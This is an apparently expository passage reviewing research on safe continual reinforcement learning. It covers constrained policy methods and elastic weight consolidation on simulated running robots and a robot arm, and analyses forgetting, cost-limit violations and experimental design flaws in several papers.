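In the 2026 paper, Coursey and colleagues kept these two benchmarks and added a robot arm. The arm must close a faucet, push a button and close a drawer, then do all three again, with 2 million steps for each of the six stages. A coffee mug stands between the arm and its goal. The cost of each step is the mug's tilt in degrees, up to 90 when it lies on its side. Each episode lasts 500 steps, even if the mug falls over.

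They trained each algorithm with five seeds and gave the constrained algorithms a cost limit of 25. Final reward is the average over the last 20 episodes of each visit to a task, except for the arm, where they report success rate instead. Forgetting is the normalised measure from the first section, so a value of 0.5 means a robot returning to a task has lost half of what it gained in training. Total cost is the cost per visit to a task, including cost below the limit.

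The cost totals rank the methods but do not show how often each one exceeded the speed limit. The 2025 paper defines the total as a sum over every training step. On the intact cheetah, unconstrained PPO finished with a reward of 3,892, which over 1,000 steps requires an average speed of at least 3.9 metres per second. At that speed most steps should exceed the limit, so the total for a visit of a million steps should be in the hundreds of thousands. The 2026 paper reports 20,007, so the totals probably add up one average per batch instead.

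### Forgetting under a constraint

The table shows averages over all tasks and seeds.

| Benchmark | Method | Final reward or success | Normalised forgetting | Total cost per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | PPO | 2,079 | 0.242 | 7,368 |
| HalfCheetah | CPO | 1,536 | 0.588 | 496 |
| HalfCheetah | PPO-Lagrangian | 1,554 | 0.284 | 831 |
| HalfCheetah | PID multiplier | 1,488 | 0.242 | 577 |
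| Ant | PPO | 3,282 | 0.022 | 9,181 |
| Ant | CPO | 2,709 | 0.303 | 886 |
| Ant | PPO-Lagrangian | 2,676 | 0.001 | 1,010 |
| Ant | PID multiplier | 2,689 | 0.013 | 801 |
| Robot arm | PPO | 89% | 0.440 | 112,210 |
| Robot arm | CPO | 85% | 0.560 | 68,818 |
| Robot arm | PPO-Lagrangian | 12% | 0.025 | 55,758 |
| Robot arm | PID multiplier | 1% | −0.618 | 18,057 |

On the cheetah, all three constrained methods cut the total cost by about 90% and lost about a quarter of the reward. CPO forgot about twice as much as the others. When the back leg was removed for the second time, CPO's reward started 2,078 below where it had ended the first time. Its average final reward on that task was 1,657, so the robot was probably making no forward progress when the task returned.

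In the 2026 paper's table, the PID multiplier has a normalised forgetting of 0.242, the same as plain PPO and PPO with a mechanism designed to prevent forgetting. The table therefore doesn't support the paper's description of the constrained methods, including the PID multiplier, as having higher normalised forgetting than the continual-learning methods.

The PPO-based methods can have near-zero values on the ant even when they forget a task, because gains on other tasks offset the loss. When the front legs went missing again, PPO-Lagrangian started 537 below its earlier reward. It started 222 and 310 above its earlier reward on the other two tasks, because practice on one version of the ant had improved its walking on the others. These changes average to a loss of about 2. Most methods also had little to forget at first because they approached good performance on the ant only towards the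 end of the sequence, whereas CPO learned faster and had more to forget.

On the arm, low forgetting mostly reflects a failure to learn. The PID version's success rate never changed by more than about one percentage point between visits, but the rate was so close to zero that dividing that change by the gain from training gave −0.618. Of the three constrained methods, only CPO learned the tasks. Its total cost was about 39% below PPO's, but both costs varied so much between seeds that the difference is uncertain.

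The cost limit may explain much of this failure. Coursey and colleagues justify a limit of 25 by saying that a tilt of 25 degrees should be acceptable, but the limit applies to the total cost over an episode. An average tilt of 0.05 degrees over 500 steps reaches the limit, and a mug on its side exceeds it in a single step. Under the plain multiplier rule with their step size of 0.032, a batch with an average episode cost of 1,000 would add 31 to the multiplier. A few such batches could make avoiding the mug far more important than any task. CPO does not accumulate a multiplier in this way, which may be why it kept learning.

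### Cost spikes when the task changes

The arm's rule about the mug is the same in every task, but CPO's cost rose sharply when the arm first switched from the faucet to the button. It rose again when the button task returned later, although CPO had already learned to push the button. Coursey and colleagues conclude that CPO catastrophically forgets the constraint when the reward changes.

Forgetting cannot fully explain the first spike, because CPO had never learned to reach for the button without disturbing the mug. A policy trained to avoid the mug on the way to the faucet may fail to avoid it on another path. The second spike is better evidence of forgetting. An outdated multiplier cannot explain either spike, since CPO carries none over, so the remaining possible causes are the old policy and the old critics.

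A direct test would apply the forgetting measure to cost, which Coursey and colleagues do not report.

They contrast CPO with Safe EWC, one of their own methods, which showed no such spikes around the changes they plotted. But over whole visits to the button task, Safe EWC's average total cost was 42,172 and CPO's was 8,388. Safe EWC succeeded in 39% of episodes and CPO in all of them. The spread between seeds was large for both, but the totals are no evidence that avoiding the spikes made Safe EWC safer on this task. Unconstrained PPO also succeeded every time, with the lowest average cost of any method, 4,296. Pushing the button evidently doesn't require tipping the mug, so the low success of the cautious methods was not necessary for safety there.

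On the running robots, CPO, Safe EWC and an unconstrained method all had more violations at the start of a task. Damage and repair are likely to affect cost differently. When the cheetah was missing a front leg, even unconstrained PPO moved it slowly enough that the total cost was only 903, so the constraint seldom mattered. After a repair, the robot could again run fast enough to break the limit, and a multiplier that had fallen while the leg was missing would be too low.

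The cost totals are consistent with this delay. On the intact cheetah, PPO-Lagrangian had a total cost of 1,611, compared with 1,075 for the PID version, which reacts faster. But PPO-Lagrangian might have had a higher cost even if the task had not changed, and Coursey and colleagues do not say whether they reset the multipliers when it did. We therefore cannot tell from their results how much harm an outdated multiplier does. Measuring that would require comparing runs that keep the multiplier with otherwise identical runs that reset it.

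### Elastic weight consolidation

A neural network forgets an old task when training on a new one changes the weights that the old task depends on. *Elastic weight consolidation* (EWC), which *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016) introduced, makes those weights harder to change. It adds a penalty to the training loss on the new task:

$$\mathcal L(\theta)=\mathcal L_{\text{new}}(\theta)+\sum_i\frac{\lambda}{2}\,F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)^2,\qquad F_i=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big(\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta_i}\log\pi_{\theta^*}(a_n|s_n)\Big)^2.$$

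Here θ\* holds the weights at the end of the old task, and the N samples are states and actions from that task. The *importance* F_i is large if a small change in weight i would noticeably change the probabilities of the old actions. The constant λ scales the penalty. With λ = 10, moving a weight by 0.5 adds 1.25 to the loss if its importance is 1, but only 0.0125 if its importance is 0.01. The network can therefore learn the new task mainly by changing weights that mattered little for the old task.

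EWC resembles a trust region. Its importances estimate the diagonal entries of H, the matrix that CPO uses to approximate the KL divergence. If the other entries of H are small, the penalty is roughly λ times the divergence between the old policy and the current one, averaged over the old task's states. Unlike a trust region, which limits a single update, EWC discourages the policy from ever moving far from where it was at the end of training on an earlier task.

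The method needs a signal when a task ends, so that it can store the weights and calculate their importance. Coursey and colleagues add a separate penalty after every stage, so in the eighth stage the cheetah's policy has seven penalties, three of them from earlier stages with the intact robot. As the penalties accumulate, new learning becomes harder. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), in a replication also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, found a mild form of this effect in image classification, where EWC greatly reduced forgetting but slightly slowed learning of new tasks.

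In the 2026 experiments, adding EWC to PPO did not change normalised forgetting on the cheetah. It lowered forgetting from 0.022 to 0.008 on the ant and from 0.440 to 0.366 on the arm. Coursey and colleagues report no spread for normalised forgetting, so these reductions may be partly due to chance.

### Adding safety to elastic weight consolidation

EWC protects the old policy whether or not it was safe. Coursey and colleagues propose two ways to take cost into account. *Safe EWC* trains PPO with EWC on the reward minus β times the cost, with β fixed at 5. *Cost-Fisher EWC* (CF-EWC) keeps the original reward and divides each sample's contribution to a weight's importance by 1 plus the sample's cost, so it protects weights less if they mattered mainly for unsafe behaviour.

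| Benchmark | Method | Final reward or success | Normalised forgetting | Total cost per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | PPO with EWC | 2,037 | 0.242 | 6,423 |
| HalfCheetah | Safe EWC | 1,631 | 0.180 | 393 |
| HalfCheetah | CF-EWC | 2,067 | 0.221 | 6,294 |
| Ant | PPO with EWC | 3,645 | 0.008 | 11,062 |
| Ant | Safe EWC | 2,690 | 0.051 | 312 |
| Ant | CF-EWC | 3,740 | 0.006 | 11,209 |
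| Robot arm | PPO with EWC | 88% | 0.366 | 130,253 |
| Robot arm | Safe EWC | 14% | 0.070 | 25,014 |
| Robot arm | CF-EWC | 79% | 0.510 | 126,259 |

Safe EWC had the lowest cost of any method on both running robots, with about the same reward as the constrained methods. Its penalty works well on these robots because the reward per step is roughly the speed, and a robot that exceeds the speed limit would need to run about 5 metres per second faster to make up for the penalty. Exceeding the speed limit therefore almost never increases the reward after the penalty. The penalty does not depend on the cost limit, so Safe EWC solves a stricter problem than CPO, which is allowed a cost of up to 25.

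A fixed penalty coefficient does not carry over to a different cost scale. Coursey and colleagues kept the coefficient β at 5 for the arm, so a mug on its side subtracted 450 from the reward at every step. Safe EWC succeeded in only 14% of episodes. A learned multiplier should remove the need to choose β by hand, but PPO-Lagrangian did no better on the arm, perhaps because the cost limit was very strict.

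CF-EWC had nearly the same costs as PPO with EWC. On the running robots, a step costs at most 1, so CF-EWC can reduce a sample's weight by at most half. More importantly, CF-EWC's reward does not discourage unsafe behaviour on the current task, so even if the network forgets an unsafe habit, PPO can relearn it whenever it increases the reward.

It is unclear how much EWC contributes to Safe EWC, because the ablation adds EWC to PPO and then adds the cost penalty, but never tests PPO with only the penalty. That combination might have done as well as Safe EWC. On the cheetah, forgetting fell only when the penalty was added. On the ant, the penalty raised forgetting from 0.008 to 0.051. On the arm, forgetting fell from 0.366 to 0.070, but success fell from 88% to 14%.

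Another ablation moved the penalty from the reward to the loss function. The results match those of PPO with EWC in every digit, including the standard deviations. Coursey and colleagues suggest that the cost term was too weak relative to the others. A simpler explanation is that the recorded cost of a batch does not depend on the current weights, so adding it to the loss does not change the gradient. With the same seeds, training would then be identical to training without the penalty. If so, the ablation effectively removed the safety penalty rather than weakening it.

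They also tried *experience replay*, which mixes stored data from earlier tasks into each PPO update. It had the lowest forgetting on the cheetah, at 0.173, but its final reward was only 505. It ran out of memory on the other two benchmarks.

### Does the constraint cause the forgetting?

Coursey and colleagues describe a fundamental tension between satisfying constraints and avoiding forgetting. If constraints themselves caused forgetting, PPO-Lagrangian and the PID version should forget more than plain PPO, which has no constraint but is otherwise much the same. On the cheetah, the average loss of reward on returning to a task was 660 for PPO, 626 for PPO-Lagrangian and 517 for the PID version. The constrained robots also had less reward to lose. After normalising for this, PPO-Lagrangian forgot slightly more than PPO, and the PID version forgot the same amount as PPO. On the ant, both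 constrained methods forgot slightly less than PPO. The arm gives no useful comparison because neither constrained method learned the tasks.

The evidence for a conflict therefore comes mainly from CPO, whose loss on the cheetah averaged 1,289. But CPO differs from PPO in more than its constraint. It builds on TRPO, and the experiments include no unconstrained TRPO for comparison. On the cheetah, CPO's network also had 128 neurons per layer, compared with 32 for the PPO-based methods. Network size alone is an unlikely explanation, because on the ant the PID version had the larger network and CPO still forgot more. Larger policy steps are not an obvious explanation either, since CPO's KL limit was 0.01 and the PPO-based methods stopped an update at 0.02. Training TRPO with and without a multiplier, using networks of equal size, would help separate these effects.

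The tuning also favoured the EWC methods. Coursey and colleagues tuned PPO and the constrained methods only on the first task of each sequence. They tuned PPO with EWC on the first two tasks followed by a return to the first, so its settings were chosen partly for low forgetting. They reused those settings for both of their own methods. For the PID version, they list the network and batch sizes they tuned but no controller gains, although the gains largely determine how it reacts.

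The 2025 paper is weaker evidence for a conflict than it first appears, because it compares CPO with PPO plus EWC and with Safe EWC, but not with plain PPO. On returning to the intact cheetah, CPO had lost 46.6% of its final reward, compared with 26.1% for PPO with EWC and 19.6% for Safe EWC. Coursey and colleagues credit EWC with the difference, but the later results suggest that much of it came from using PPO. When the back leg was missing, PPO with EWC lost slightly more than CPO, 71.8% compared with 67.9%.

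The two papers are not fully independent. They report the same costs and rewards for CPO on the ant, to the last printed digit, so these results apparently come from the same runs. Where the experiments differ, the results can change a lot. Safe EWC's total cost for the cheetah without a front leg was 17 in the 2025 paper and 359 in the 2026 paper, with a standard deviation of 613 in the 2026 paper.

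### Keeping safety and old skills on a real arm

*Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Josifovski, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports the comparison that the Vanderbilt studies lack. A policy was trained in simulation and then continued learning on an industrial robot arm, with and without a safety objective and with and without EWC. The arm had to reach a target by moving two joints without hitting their rotation limits. Pretraining covered four targets and a wide range of simulated physical properties. The arm then practised on one target at a time, with 100 episodes per target, each lasting up to 10 seconds.

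The learner, PCRPO, works much like CRPO, except that near the cost limit it combines the reward and cost gradients. If the gradients conflict, it first removes the part of each that opposes the other. During adaptation, the cost limit was a tenth of its value in pretraining.

Over five seeds, the results on the physical arm and in a realistic simulation followed the same pattern:

| Objective during adaptation | Without EWC | With EWC |
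|---|---|---|
| Reward only | Slightly higher reward, but the arm overshot and hit its joint limits | Same problem |
| Reward and safety | Low cost and fast adaptation, but worse on the other targets | Low cost and similar performance on all targets, but slower adaptation |

Only the combination of safety and EWC improved overall performance across all four targets, compared with using the pretrained policy unchanged. Low cost and retention were therefore compatible on this task. However, the combination slowed adaptation, including progress to a safe policy on targets where the pretrained one did badly. Retention and safety conflict here because EWC also preserves old behaviour that needs to change.

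This was an easier problem than adapting to a lost leg. Pretraining had already covered all four targets, so EWC only had to keep the network near a policy that worked fairly well on all of them. Coursey and colleagues' robots had to learn to control each damaged body for the first time while EWC pulled them towards policies for other bodies.

Josifovski and colleagues also tested a grasping task. After adaptation with safety and EWC, success on the real arm rose from 20% to 60%, and collisions stopped. With five seeds, this may be a rise from only one success to three. The test compared the full method with no adaptation, so it does not show what EWC added.

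### When nobody announces the change

Josifovski and colleagues' method cannot detect when conditions move outside those it trained on, and all the EWC methods above must be told when a task ends. *Online Reinforcement Learning in Non-Stationary Context-Driven Environments* (Hamadanian, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2023) presents an algorithm that needs no task labels. It keeps old data, looks for experiences that differ from current conditions, and constrains each update so that the policy's outputs on those experiences change little. In simulated control and computer-systems tasks, it outperformed other methods in changing conditions and roughly matched an agent trained offline on all the conditions together.

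Those experiments have no cost limit, but the method treats retention as a constraint on the update, much as CPO treats cost. An algorithm could in principle impose both constraints. The trust region would then have to contain a policy that is safe on the new task and close to the old policy on old data. After a large task change, the region may contain no such policy, and CPO's recovery step handles only one constraint.

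Another approach is to change the safety rules before conditions become dangerous. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) does this for a simulated car merging onto a motorway while traffic density, other drivers' aggressiveness and sensor noise change. Its method, LILAC+, predicts these conditions and replaces unsafe actions with safer ones. It requires larger gaps when it predicts denser traffic, and tightens the rules further if conditions are likely to change faster than the car has recently managed to adapt.

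LILAC+ also spreads a fixed cost budget over the remaining steps. If the car has 10 units of cost left for 50 steps, each step may cost at most 0.2. Predicted risk and fast change lower this threshold. Because the threshold applies to each action, it does not rely on a multiplier to rise after a violation.

| Method | Violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 165.1 | 177.6 |
| Fixed constraints | 4.8 | 119.5 |
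| LILAC+ | 1.6 | 109.7 |

These are averages over 30 runs from ten seeds under strong changes. Fixed constraints removed 97% of the violations, and LILAC+ removed two thirds of the rest but lost another 8% of the reward. A stricter set of fixed constraints might have achieved something similar, but Tomashevskiy does not test one. However, LILAC+ kept slightly less clearance from other vehicles than the fixed constraints did, which suggests that it was more cautious at the right moments rather than simply more cautious overall.

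The car reads the current traffic conditions directly from the simulator, which a real car could not do. Tomashevskiy acknowledges that poor predictions could produce the wrong constraints, especially after an abrupt or unfamiliar change, and that the method needs a safe action to be available. The experiments do not measure forgetting or compare LILAC+ with CPO or PPO-Lagrangian.
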